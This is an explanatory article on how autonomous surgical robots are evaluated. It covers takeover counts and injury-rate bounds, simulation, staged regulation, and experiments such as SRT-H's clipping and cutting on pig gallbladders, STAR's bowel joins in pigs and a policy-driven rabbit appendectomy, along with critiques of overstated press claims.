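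### Takeovers hide the harm

Nobody could ethically begin by testing the robot alone, so a surgeon would stand by for the early patients. If the robot was about to cut the wrong duct, the surgeon would take over and the trial would record no injury. The trial's injury rate would therefore reflect the combined performance of the robot and the surgeon.

Suppose 1,000 supervised operations end with no injuries and 20 takeovers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the injury rate, but only for supervised use. If a quarter of the takeovers prevented an injury, the robot alone would have injured five patients, or 0.5%. If all of them did, it would have injured 20, and the upper bound would be 2.9%. Estimating the unsupervised robot's injury rate therefore requires knowing what would have happened in those 20 operations if the surgeon had not taken over.

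Surgeons can help a robot without taking over. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on appendectomies in four live rabbits, all of which survived. A surgeon finished one of the operations by hand, and in the other three the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which surgical phase came next. A trial of whether a robot can operate alone would therefore have to count both takeovers and keypresses, as well as survival.

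The takeover rate is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the injury rate. A cautious surgeon takes over early and often, while one who has come to trust the robot may wait too long, so the rate can fall without the robot improving. The rate also depends on the setting. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021) reports that people testing the STAR bowel-sewing robot made an average of 0.34 extra attempts to adjust its position by hand in live pigs, compared with 0.17 on tissue outside the body. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of the takeover rate useful for planning, but they reject safety claims that simply extend its downward trend.

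Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tried to work out what would have happened if its operators had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 with nobody there. For each takeover, engineers fed the recorded sensor data into the software version that had been running at the time and simulated the car's next few seconds. If its path crossed that of another road user, they modelled how that person would have braked or swerved. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added another 29, so a count of real contacts alone would have missed most of the total. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which suggests that the number of takeovers mainly reflected the operators' caution.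 The company was assessing its own cars, and Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive.

Surgeons could review takeovers in a similar way. Engineers could compute the robot's next movement from the saved camera images, and a panel could watch the recording up to the takeover and judge whether that movement would have caused harm. Predicting the consequences is harder than it is for cars, because the simulator would have to model how soft tissue stretches and tears, and a burn may not leak for days. Reviewers would also have to look at operations without a takeover, because surgeons miss a substantial share of bile duct injuries during the operation.

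### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of operations at little cost and include rare emergencies that might never occur in a trial, but its results are only as good as its model of the tissue. Yee and colleagues used a simulator containing rabbit organs rebuilt from depth-camera recordings to choose among 31 designs for their appendectomy policy. They set the tissue's stiffness to typical values rather than fitting it to the specimen.

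The chosen design failed a safety check in 3 of 16 simulated runs (19%) because an instrument moved more than 10 mm away from the point where it entered the body. On the real robot, with a dead rabbit, it passed the check in all 15 sessions. The simulated failure rate may still be about right, since 15 clean sessions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The rates are hard to compare, though, because the real sessions lasted longer than the simulated runs.

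The experiment gave stronger evidence against relying on a simpler test, which compares a policy's predicted movements with a surgeon's recorded movements. As the team allowed training to alter more of the software that interprets the images, the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs that failed the safety check rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who relied on the recordings would have chosen one of the most dangerous versions. Simulation is therefore useful for rejecting bad designs, but simulated successes cannot replace operations on patients in these formulas.

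### A staged route to patients

The IDEAL framework sets out stages for testing new operations and surgical devices. Its name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term monitoring. Marcus, Ramirez and Khan (2024), in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*, and a large group of co-authors adapted it to robots. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American society of keyhole surgeons, describe how a robot with artificial intelligence would go through it:

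| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developers test the software by itself, then the robot in simulators |
| 1 and 2a | Surgeons try the robot on its first patients and report problems in a standard form |
| 2b | Several hospitals follow groups of patients, and experts agree on whom to include in a trial and what to measure |
| 3 | A randomised trial compares the robot with an appropriate alternative |
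| 4 | Hospitals monitor results after the robot is in wide use |

Stage 1 involves fewer than ten patients, according to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. If none of nine patients were injured, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 28%, so this stage can reveal only gross failures. A stage 2b study of 300 patients with no injuries could lower the bound to 1%. Only stage 3 or 4 could lower it to surgeons' own rates.

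A robot meant to work alone would need a second schedule for withdrawing the surgeon. The surgeon might begin with a hand on the stop button, then move to the next room, and later elsewhere in the hospital. At each step, the researchers would count every takeover as a possible injury until reviewers ruled out an injury. They would also have to decide in advance how many takeovers would send the robot back a step.

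Randomised trials are difficult in surgery because surgeons and patients often have strong preferences, surgeons get better with practice during the trial, and the technology changes before trials finish (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, 2025). Surgeons' improvement should matter less when the robot does the operating itself, but changing technology is a bigger problem, because a software update can change how every copy of the robot operates. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) therefore calls for continuous evaluation as robots become more autonomous. One practical way to do this is for the maker and the regulator to agree beforehand which changes the maker may make and which tests each new version must pass.

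*Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found most surgical robots still at stages 0 to 2b. Only the robots from Intuitive, the maker of da Vinci, had been fully evaluated, after more than 20 years. Competition between companies can push hospitals to adopt a robot before the evidence is complete. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, which reviewed 129 studies published up to May 2022, found that autonomous functions were further behind, all at stage 0.

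### Whether so much proof is too much to ask

Requiring thousands of operations could delay patients' access to a useful robot for years, and a small company might never be able to afford the trial. Guzman and colleagues accept that both too much and too little regulation can harm patients. They want large trials for autonomous systems but leave the minimum number of procedures unspecified, writing it as "X". RAND noted that it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars until many are on the road, and it may likewise be impossible to measure the risk of the rarest surgical harms until many robots are in use.

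Regulators could allow supervised use on much less evidence, since the surgeon limits the damage while data accumulate. Guzman and colleagues would require hospitals to enter high-risk systems in a registry, with triggers that shut a system down automatically. In 10,000 planned gallbladder removals, surgeons would cause about 10 major bile duct injuries at their current rate, so a robot that caused 30 would stand out. But this approach works only while a surgeon is present. If a robot operating alone had a high injury rate, the registry would show it only after patients had been injured.

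The objection is strongest where the alternative is no operation at all. If a regulator in a region without surgeons accepted a robot that seriously injured 3% of patients, about 100 operations with no serious injury would meet the standard. A surgeon would probably still need to stand by during those 100 operations, and each time the surgeon took over and might have prevented a serious injury would have to count as a serious injury.

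## Experiments on animal organs outside the body

Researchers often test a new surgical policy on organs from slaughtered animals before trying it in live animals. In these ex vivo tests, the robot handles real tissue without putting a patient or live animal at risk. In July 2025, a team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical published results for SRT-H, a robot that completed the clipping and cutting phase of a cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal) on all eight pig gallbladders in its test. In this phase, the robot clips the gallbladder's duct and artery closed and cuts through both.

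### How SRT-H chooses its movements

SRT-H uses a research version of the da Vinci robot, in which two policies replace the surgeon at the console. A high-level policy selects what to do next and describes it in words. A low-level policy turns those words into instrument movements.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains the timing. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the main camera and produces three outputs:

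- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, which names one of 18 kinds of small movement, such as "move right arm to the right"
- a correction flag, which is true if the robot needs to correct itself and false if it doesn't

The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false. It uses that instruction and the current images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments to compute roughly the next two seconds of movement.

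In one of the team's videos, the robot corrects a mistake. It is supposed to clip one tube, but the clip applier moves toward the duct and the artery together. The high-level policy, which was trained on recordings of similar mistakes, sets the flag to true in response to the new images. It then sends the low-level policy an instruction to shift the instrument in place of the instruction to place a clip. Once the images look normal again, the flag returns to false, the task instruction resumes, and the applier closes on a single tube.

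In another video, the applier overshoots the tube and comes back. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the team wanted a robot that could recover from "small, non-critical mistakes", and these videos show the robot correcting its aim before it does any damage. They don't show what it would do after clipping or cutting the wrong tissue.

Using words also lets people steer the robot. According to The Robot Report, SRT-H responds to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head", so a surgeon could correct it without taking over the controls. This helps only when a surgeon is supervising.

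### What the robot learned from

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) released the recordings behind SRT-H. They contain about 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, or about 20 hours of work on 34 pig gallbladders. For a recovery, the person at the console deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, such as beside the tissue it should have grasped, and then showed how to correct it. The recoveries were meant to reduce drift.

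The team had to guess which errors the robot would make. Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins, called this becoming "a bit of a robot whisperer" in an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). If the robot made a mistake that nobody had thought of, the data would contain no matching recovery, and the policy would have to adapt one from a similar mistake.

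The number of recordings also makes the data look more varied than they are, because the thousands of movements the policy had to copy came from only 34 different anatomies. The operators got hundreds of demonstrations from each organ by using clips that didn't lock and stopping the scissors before they closed. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition of each task. For the other cutting demonstrations, the team calculated the final closing movement of the scissors and added it to the data afterwards.

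Hansen and colleagues explain that SRT-H learned from demonstrations recorded by two research assistants without clinical jobs, whom a surgical resident had trained. One of them made 94% of the demonstrations. Some news reports misidentified the demonstrators. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* (2025) said the robots had learned from videos of human surgeons. Using research assistants lowers the cost of training, since a laboratory doesn't need to occupy surgeons for weeks. But SRT-H mostly copied one person's hand movements on prepared organs, and the recordings contain little of the judgement a surgeon uses when an operation stops going to plan.

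### The test on eight gallbladders

The team divided the phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to one side. It places two clips close together at the lower end of the left tube, which is usually the duct, and a third at the upper end, then cuts between the second and third. It does the same to the right tube, usually the artery. After every clip and every cut, the instrument returns to its starting position so a person can load a new clip or change the tool.

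SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, without human intervention. Of these 136 tasks, 64 were returns to the starting position, which are presumably the easiest, 48 were clips, 16 were cuts and 8 were grasps. Cutting is the only one of these actions that cannot be reversed, and the robot did it only 16 times. Eight successful operations are also consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

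Each operation took roughly five minutes, according to Newser, and ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per operation. Its perfect score thus depended heavily on its ability to correct errors, some of which would probably have ended in failure otherwise.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also gives the accuracy of the high-level policy: 97% for the task instruction, 95% for the correction flag and 70% for the corrective instruction. The policy would run about 100 times in five minutes, so if it was as accurate during the operations, it would have issued about three wrong task instructions and five wrong flags in each one. All eight operations still succeeded, perhaps because the policy replaced each instruction after three seconds. Moving in the wrong direction for three seconds does little harm in open space but could be enough to close the scissors on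 the wrong tube.

The team also compared the robot with one expert surgeon, using instruments modified to make the movements without clipping or cutting so that both could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore could not measure which of them operated more safely. The robot was nearly 41% slower, but its instruments travelled a shorter distance and moved more smoothly. Krieger told Science Friday that the team had run the robot slowly so that people could step in, so the difference in time is weak evidence of how fast it could work.

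To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team ran ablations, which are tests with one part removed or replaced. One version had no corrective instructions, and another had no cameras on the instruments. A third replaced the two policies with a single one that turned images directly into movements. In a fourth, the high-level policy did not get a round of extra training on language corrections. The team compared success, time and recovery from errors, and the abstract of *SRT-H* reports that the two-policy design made the robot better at recovering. This supports the team's explanation of the perfect score, though the tests used prepared organs.

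In the experiment, cameras on the instrument shafts helped the robot judge depth. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors*, point out that an instrument with an extra camera cannot fit through a trocar. The version of SRT-H that succeeded eight times therefore probably could not enter a closed abdomen without hardware changes.

Sheng and colleagues built a policy that works without these extra cameras. They trained part of it to estimate depth from the two slightly different views of an ordinary surgical camera, using 30,000 computer-generated image pairs and some real recordings. They report better results than earlier methods on tasks that included knot tying and the dissection of an animal organ outside the body. The extra cameras may therefore be unnecessary, but SRT-H might not keep its success rate without them.

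### The parts of the operation that people did or left out

*Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) lists 11 main steps in a robotic gallbladder removal. SRT-H did three of them, clipping the duct, clipping the artery and cutting both, and it also grasped the gallbladder to pull it aside. The table compares the whole operation with the experiment. Hansen and colleagues describe the set-up for the training organs, and the team presumably prepared the eight test organs the same way.

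| Part of the operation | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Enter the abdomen and place the trocars | Left out; an open frame marked where the instruments would enter |
| Expose the gallbladder and hold it up | People set up a third robotic arm and a rack, which stayed still |
| Free the duct and artery from the tissue around them | People did this beforehand |
| Grasp the neck of the gallbladder | Robot |
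| Clip and cut the duct and artery | Robot, with people loading clips and changing tools |
| Peel the gallbladder off the liver and remove it in a bag | Left out |
| Check for bleeding and close the wounds | Left out |

Dissection is probably the most important step that SRT-H did not perform. In a patient, the surgeon has to find the structures and decide whether it is safe to cut while clearing tissue to reach the critical view of safety. In these experiments, people cleared the tissue and made that decision before the robot started.

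The researchers also excluded about 10% of the organs because of their anatomy, for example when the artery branched or crossed the duct. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but a hospital could not do the same, because such an anomaly may become visible only once the gallbladder is partly dissected. A robot working alone would have to recognise that the anatomy was outside its training and respond safely, and the experiment tested neither ability.

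The set-up also appears to have made it impossible for the robot to cut the main bile duct. Hansen and colleagues clamped the open end of the gallbladder's duct to stop bile from leaking out. A duct with an open end no longer leads into the main bile duct, so the robot could not have followed it too far and cut the wrong structure. The eight successful operations therefore cannot show how often the robot would injure the bile duct.

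A dead organ does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. In a living patient, blood from a torn artery can cover the duct within seconds, and the surgeon has to find and close the tear despite the poor view. The team put red dye on one organ to imitate blood, and the robot still worked well although nothing in its training data looked like this. This suggests that a change of colour alone does not disrupt the policy. But the dye did not keep flowing as blood would, and the robot did not have to stop it.

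A well-placed clip on a dead organ is weaker evidence of success, because a clip on a living artery has to hold against blood pressure for days. In an ex vivo test, a clip can look perfect and still be too loose to prevent bleeding in a living patient.

### "Without human help"

The robot did only the middle part of the operation and removed no gallbladders. Newser nevertheless reported that robots had operated "without human help" and had completed eight gallbladder removals. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years* made much the same claim.

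The researchers are partly responsible for the confusion, because their abstract describes the robot as "operating fully autonomously without human intervention". This is accurate for the 17 tasks but easy to misread as a claim about the whole operation. The abstract also calls the result "step-level autonomy", which is the better description. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, but this is a minor limitation because human surgeons also rely on an assistant for it. People also did the dissection, which was a much larger contribution.

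People were also ready to take over throughout the test, so this was supervised autonomy. When Science Friday's interviewer asked whether the robot would work independently or with a surgeon watching, Krieger answered, "Always surgeon supervision." He told Medical Design Briefs that the team does not aim to replace surgeons. His team has therefore not proposed that SRT-H operate unsupervised, though this experiment might seem to support that use.

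Some of Krieger's other remarks went further than the evidence. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* quotes him comparing SRT-H to a robot taught to "navigate any road, in any condition". He was contrasting it with his group's earlier bowel-sewing robot, STAR, which needed specially marked tissue and a fixed plan. SRT-H is much more flexible than STAR, but its makers removed organs with unusual anatomy before testing it, so the tests don't show that it can handle such cases.

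### The shortage of training data

Krieger said that getting the right training data was the hardest part of the project. Hospitals record many operations on video, but regulations and robot manufacturers often prevent researchers from getting the movement data that imitation learning also needs. Researchers can instead make recordings in a laboratory, as the SRT-H team did, but this takes months and covers one phase of one operation. In 2026 several groups tried to use fewer of these recordings by also training on video without movement data.

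Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, estimated the missing movements from the video. For each frame, their software draws a computer model of the instrument and adjusts its position until the drawing matches the image. The changes in position between frames give an approximate record of the instrument's movement. The team then trained policies on a mixture of these videos and precise recordings made on a phantom, an artificial model of the organ. They used 700 demonstrations of each kind for a task in which scissors cut the gallbladder's duct or artery after a person has placed the clips.

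The estimated positions were wrong by an average of 9.5 mm for the scissors and 6.3 mm for a needle holder. Both errors are larger than the width of a typical human cystic duct, the tube the scissors are supposed to cut. They matter less than their size suggests because the policy learns from the change in position between frames, so a constant error cancels out. Chen and colleagues also gave the videos half the weight of the precise recordings during training.

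The policies were tested on the phantom, on normal pig gallbladders and on abnormal ones, in which the duct and artery had swapped sides or the dissection was incomplete. Adding video substantially improved results on real tissue and mostly preserved performance on the phantom. Including abnormal organs makes this a useful step beyond the SRT-H test, which avoided unusual anatomy.

But the videos for the cutting task came from *ImitateCholec*, so they showed pig organs in the same laboratory with the same type of robot. The needle task used recordings of a wider range of surgery. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from video with estimated movements, but not whether ordinary hospital videos of gallbladder surgery would work as well. Smoke, bleeding and camera motion in those videos would make the movements harder to estimate.

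Another approach is to pool data from many laboratories. Open-H-Embodiment, a shared dataset for medical robots, was used to train GR00T-H, a general model that developers can adapt to particular tasks. Chen and colleagues used GR00T-H as one of three starting points, alongside a standard imitation-learning method and a general-purpose robot model. Adding surgical video improved all three on real tissue. Even a model already trained on medical robot data benefited from examples that resembled the task, so pooling data does not remove the need to collect recordings for each operation.

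Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical WAM*, used a world model, which is software that predicts what the camera will show next. A world model can learn from video without movement data, because the next frame shows whether its prediction was right. Bao and colleagues took a model trained this way on surgical video and trained it further on a limited set of demonstrations with movement data, so that it would predict the robot's next movements together with the next images. The robot carries out the first few predicted movements and takes a new image, and the model predicts again.

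With the same demonstrations, adding the video training raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%. The gain was 20 percentage points on the task of moving a block from one peg to another. This is good evidence that video can partly replace expensive recordings, but weak evidence about surgery. The robot still failed more than a fifth of the time on exercises much simpler than an operation, and the tests of its control involved no real tissue. Bao and colleagues found a similar benefit on video of a real da Vinci robot, but that video showed practice exercises on a bench.

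Researchers can also use world models to test a policy before it controls a robot. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a model that generates video of what would happen if the robot followed the policy's movements. Reviewers judge the video against written criteria. To place the first clip successfully, for example, the applier has to surround the left tube, close, open again and leave the clip behind. If the video shows something physically impossible that affects the result, the run counts as a failure, even though the policy may not be at fault.

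### Larger tests on animal organs

A robot can repeat the same task many times on one organ, which makes it easy to overstate the size of an ex vivo test. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a robot steered a flexible camera through six pig windpipes, with seven attempts per windpipe for each version of the software. Two rounds of testing produced 231 attempts, including some by human operators. *EndoRSI* avoids this problem by treating the six windpipes as the independent units and the attempts on each as repetitions, because software that succeeds in one windpipe will probably succeed there again.

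By that standard, the SRT-H test was small but sound, since each of its eight operations used a different organ. Many more operations would be practical because the clipping and cutting take only about five minutes, although preparing each organ takes longer. A test on 300 organs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate for this phase at about 1%. If the researchers kept the organs with unusual anatomy and made the robot decide when to stop, they would also learn whether it can recognise cases it should not attempt.

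## Experiments on live animals

A living animal breathes, bleeds and has to heal, so operating on one can expose faults that would not appear in an organ from a slaughterhouse. Researchers have let software sew bowel in pigs, do three of an assistant's tasks in a live animal, and cut off the appendix in rabbits. These experiments used very few animals, and the software did only part of each operation.

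### Bowel sewn in four pigs

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports that STAR joined two cut ends of small bowel in four live pigs. This requires harder sewing than a routine appendectomy, and a leaking join lets bowel contents into the abdomen. But a surgeon first simplified the task for the robot by entering the abdomen, cutting through a loop of bowel, hanging the two ends in position with threads passed through the abdominal wall, and sticking fluorescent markers to the corners of the tissue.

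STAR then worked through a cycle:

1. It waited for the pause between breaths, projected patterned light onto the bowel and built a three-dimensional model of the tissue between the markers.
2. It computed two plans with stitches about 3 mm apart, one of which had extra stitches in the corners to prevent leaks. The operator chose between them.
3. It moved the suturing tool to the next planned point and drove the needle through during a breathing pause. The pause lasted 1.1 seconds and the needle took 0.5.
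4. An assistant cleared the loose thread, and the robot pulled the stitch tight and took a new image. If a marker had moved more than 3 mm, the software advised the operator to make a new plan.

The team added more human checks for the live pigs. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved firing the needle. STAR had no sensor to tell whether both layers of bowel were inside the tool's jaws, so a person had to watch for missed stitches. The whole procedure took about four hours, including about one hour for the robot's part.

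STAR had placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, but placed only 66% correctly in the pigs. The operator corrected the tool's position for 29 of the 86 stitches. These corrections averaged 3.9 mm and reached 8.2 mm, which is large when the stitches are 3 mm apart. Saeidi and colleagues list causes including swollen tissue, differences in the animals' size, gas leaking from the abdomen and the tool bending against the trocar.

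After a week, the team removed the joins and raised the pressure inside them until they burst or the pressure reached 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi). The team set this limit to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope. A surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand for comparison.

| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Minutes | Pressure withstood (psi) | Weight change in the week (kg) |
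|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 60 | 0.23 | +3.7 |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 56 | 0.12 | +1.9 |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | 66 | 1.2 (limit) | −1.8 |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | 67 | 1.2 (limit) | −1.7 |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 21 | 9 | 26 | 1.2 (limit) | +2.0 |

Two of the robot's four joins gave way at a fifth or less of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. Saeidi and colleagues nevertheless write that STAR could match expert surgeons at making joins that don't leak. The experiment had only one pig in the comparison group, so it cannot show whether they are right, but these figures are a poor basis for claiming equality. The robot's need for corrections was not unusual in itself, since the surgeon also repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches. However, the surgeon noticed and fixed those stitches alone, whereas STAR depended on its operator.

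STAR's better results came from artificial bowel. Four surgeons each sewed one piece by hand and one with a da Vinci robot, and STAR sewed five. The spacing of STAR's stitches varied by 26% of the average, compared with 45% by hand and 41% with da Vinci. Even spacing helps prevent leaks, but the surgeons, who were told to sew as they would in a patient, put their stitches closer together than STAR did. STAR took 55 minutes on average, about as long as the surgeons took by hand and much longer than their 32 minutes with da Vinci.

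News coverage merged the results from artificial tissue with those from live animals. Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* quoted Axel Krieger, the senior researcher, as saying that STAR had operated on four animals with "significantly better results than humans". But the significant differences were on artificial tissue, and an operator guided a third of the stitches in the animals. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* more accurately said that humans supervised the pig surgery. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review of robots for chest operations, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgery.

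### Three assistant's tasks

STAR depended on markers and planning rules written by engineers for one kind of join. Long and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), wanted software that could do several tasks using only camera images. They used reinforcement learning, in which a policy attempts a task many times in a simulator and training makes rewarded movements more likely. According to CUHK (2025), the team transferred the policies from the simulator to a real robot without further training.

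In a live animal, the robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal test, said that it kept working when the lighting and the look of the tissue changed. The result is encouraging for training in simulation, because a policy trained only on simulated tissue worked on real tissue. But the three tasks mostly required moving an instrument to the right place and closing it. None of them involved cutting or heat, which can cause irreversible damage. Someone also has to find and expose a vessel before a robot can clip it.

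The university presents the system as a surgeon's "third hand", which fairly describes what it did. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* overstates the result, since a clinical validation would require patients. Cornerstone makes the robot the team used.

### Learning an appendectomy from hand-held instruments

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues, at Seoul National University and the company Rosota, reported a policy that performed an operation up to and including the cut. They released the paper before a robotics conference had accepted it. Their work started from the shortage of training data. A da Vinci robot records its own movements, but operations with hand-held instruments produce only a video, and these made up about three-quarters of keyhole abdominal operations in an American hospital sample from 2012 to 2019.

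The team built a small logger that fits on the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the patient. A straight instrument in a trocar can only tilt in two directions, turn, and slide in or out, so a few cheap sensors can track its movement. A motion sensor measures the tilt and the turn. A light sensor measures the distance to the trocar, which gives the depth of the tip, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. The logger measured depth to within about 1.4 mm, whereas earlier attempts to estimate instrument positions from video, including *SurgVIL*, were off by 6 to 12 mm.

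The sensor readings also arrived late, with different delays. On an early version of the logger, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second after the movement, while the angle readings were almost immediate. The team mounted the logger on a robot arm whose exact position they knew, measured each delay, and shifted each recording back to match. A policy trained without this correction lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated runs, compared with 81% with it.

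A surgeon then operated on four live rabbits with loggers on the instruments. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. In most of them the surgeon rehearsed the cut by pressing the pedal with the current switched off, and only the last recording from each animal included a real cut. As with SRT-H, many demonstrations came from very few animals, and the policy had at most four examples of how living tissue responds to the current.

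The team trained a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a sequence of movements that suits the camera image and the position of the instruments. Each sequence covered 1.6 seconds, but the robot carried out only a few steps before the policy computed a new one. The team left the current opening of the jaws out of the policy's input because a policy that receives it tends to learn that closed jaws should stay closed.

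Yee and colleagues also found that pretraining a policy on dead tissue reduced its prediction error when they used a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when they used half or all of them. They conclude that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. This would limit the value of large ex vivo datasets, but the evidence is weak because the team compared the policies only on recordings and never tried the pretrained ones in an animal. If the conclusion is right, the logger could be more important than the rabbit operations, since surgeons could use it during ordinary operations on people without changing how they work.

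### One attempt in each of four rabbits

The team ran the policy on four other rabbits in one day. Two general-purpose robot arms held a grasper and a dissector, which sealed and cut the tissue with electric current. The policy had one attempt per animal.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy control (seconds) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 14.7 | – |
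| Electric current on (seconds) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Largest shift of the shaft at the trocar (mm) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.84 | – |

In the three completed operations, the policy controlled the instruments from the approach to the appendix through the final cut, without the surgeon touching them. Two of the operations began from positions partly outside the range of the demonstrations, so the policy had some tolerance for unfamiliar starting positions. It also moved gently at the trocar. The system would have stopped if the shaft had strayed 5 mm from its pivot point, and the only readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering the robot.

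In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control. A safeguard that keeps the joints within their limits stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues correctly attribute the stop to the arm's controller rather than to the policy, which is useful for improving the software. The safeguard worked as intended, but it left the operation unfinished while the animal was under anaesthesia. Without a surgeon present, a patient would be in the same position whichever component caused the stop.

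The automated part was also short, with four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the dissector, and cutting. In a person, the surgeon would also have to find the appendix, close its base, and take it out.

### What the surgeon still did

The surgeon placed the instruments in each rabbit, compared their starting positions with those in the demonstrations, and handed control to the policy. During the run, the surgeon pressed a key to signal the next phase and could take over at any time. Yee and colleagues call this shared autonomy and do not claim full autonomy.

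The policy needed the surgeon's keypresses to identify the phase of the operation, because its input covered only the last 0.2 seconds, too little to work out how far the operation had got. The team had trained a separate model to predict the phase from the video, but in the live rabbits its predictions matched the surgeon's keypresses on only 24.6% of the control steps. Picking one of the four phases at random would have matched on about 25%.

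The predictor had also performed poorly in earlier tests. In the simulator, the policy reached the appendix and closed the jaws on it in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. On a dead rabbit, the predictor jumped to the last phase, cutting, after about 10 seconds. The team attributes this to differences between the images from the endoscope used for the demonstrations and those from the one on the robot. A hospital would introduce a similar change whenever it bought a different camera. Without a surgeon, the system would have had no reliable way to determine whether to lift or cut.

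### Five conditions before the current flows

To the team's knowledge, no learned policy had fired electrosurgery in a live animal before. Electric current can burn a neighbouring organ in moments, so the system let it flow only when five conditions held together:

- the policy's signal for current exceeded a set threshold
- the policy asked for current twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
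- the system was in its armed state
- the operator's interlock permitted firing

The threshold and the repeated request filter out brief stray signals. Requiring closed jaws keeps the robot from moving a live electrode around the abdomen. Across the three operations, the jaws were closed in all 108 recorded moments of firing. This confirms that the safeguard worked but reveals little about the policy, because the system would have blocked the current if the jaws had been open.

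Before the animal tests, the team also checked the policy on recordings it had not trained on. The team set a limit of 5% for firing when the surgeon had not and 30% for failing to fire when the surgeon had. The policy's rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The stricter limit on unwanted firing makes sense because an unwanted firing can burn a hole, while a missed one causes only a short delay.

None of the five conditions depends on which tissue is between the jaws. If the policy had closed the dissector on a loop of bowel, the software's checks could all have passed, and the operator with the interlock would have been the last protection. A robot working alone would need some other way to recognise the tissue before firing the dissector.

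### When a more accurate policy behaves worse

The team chose its policy by running 31 designs in a simulator, where designs with lower prediction error tended to fail the safety check more often. For example, the policy trained on uncorrected sensor recordings predicted the surgeon's movements better than the one trained on corrected recordings, with an error of 0.138 against 0.148, yet it usually failed to lift the appendix. Prediction error is an average over moments from a surgeon's smooth operation, so being slightly out of step at the one moment when both instruments have to move together adds little to it.

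Safety scores can also mislead, because a robot can avoid failures by not doing the task. The design with the fewest safety failures, at 6%, never closed its jaws on the tissue. The team therefore picked the design that most often reached the appendix, lifted it and closed the jaws without a failure, and accepted a failure rate of 19% in the simulator. Rerunning the policy after every step instead of every third step raised that rate to 69%, although it might seem more careful.

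The team ran each design only 16 times, so the exact percentages are rough.

### Gallbladders removed by a humanoid robot

The humanoid operations of July 2026 were the least autonomous of these experiments, since a senior surgeon steered the robot from a console throughout. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Unitree G1, a cheap, general-purpose robot that anyone can buy, could hold instruments made for human hands.

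Surgeons opened the abdomen of each pig and placed four trocars. The console surgeon then used the robot to dissect the duct and artery, reach the critical view of safety and peel the gallbladder off the liver. No clip applier fitted the robot, so people moved one of its arms aside and placed the clips by hand. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue in the first operation, but a human assistant did most of that work.

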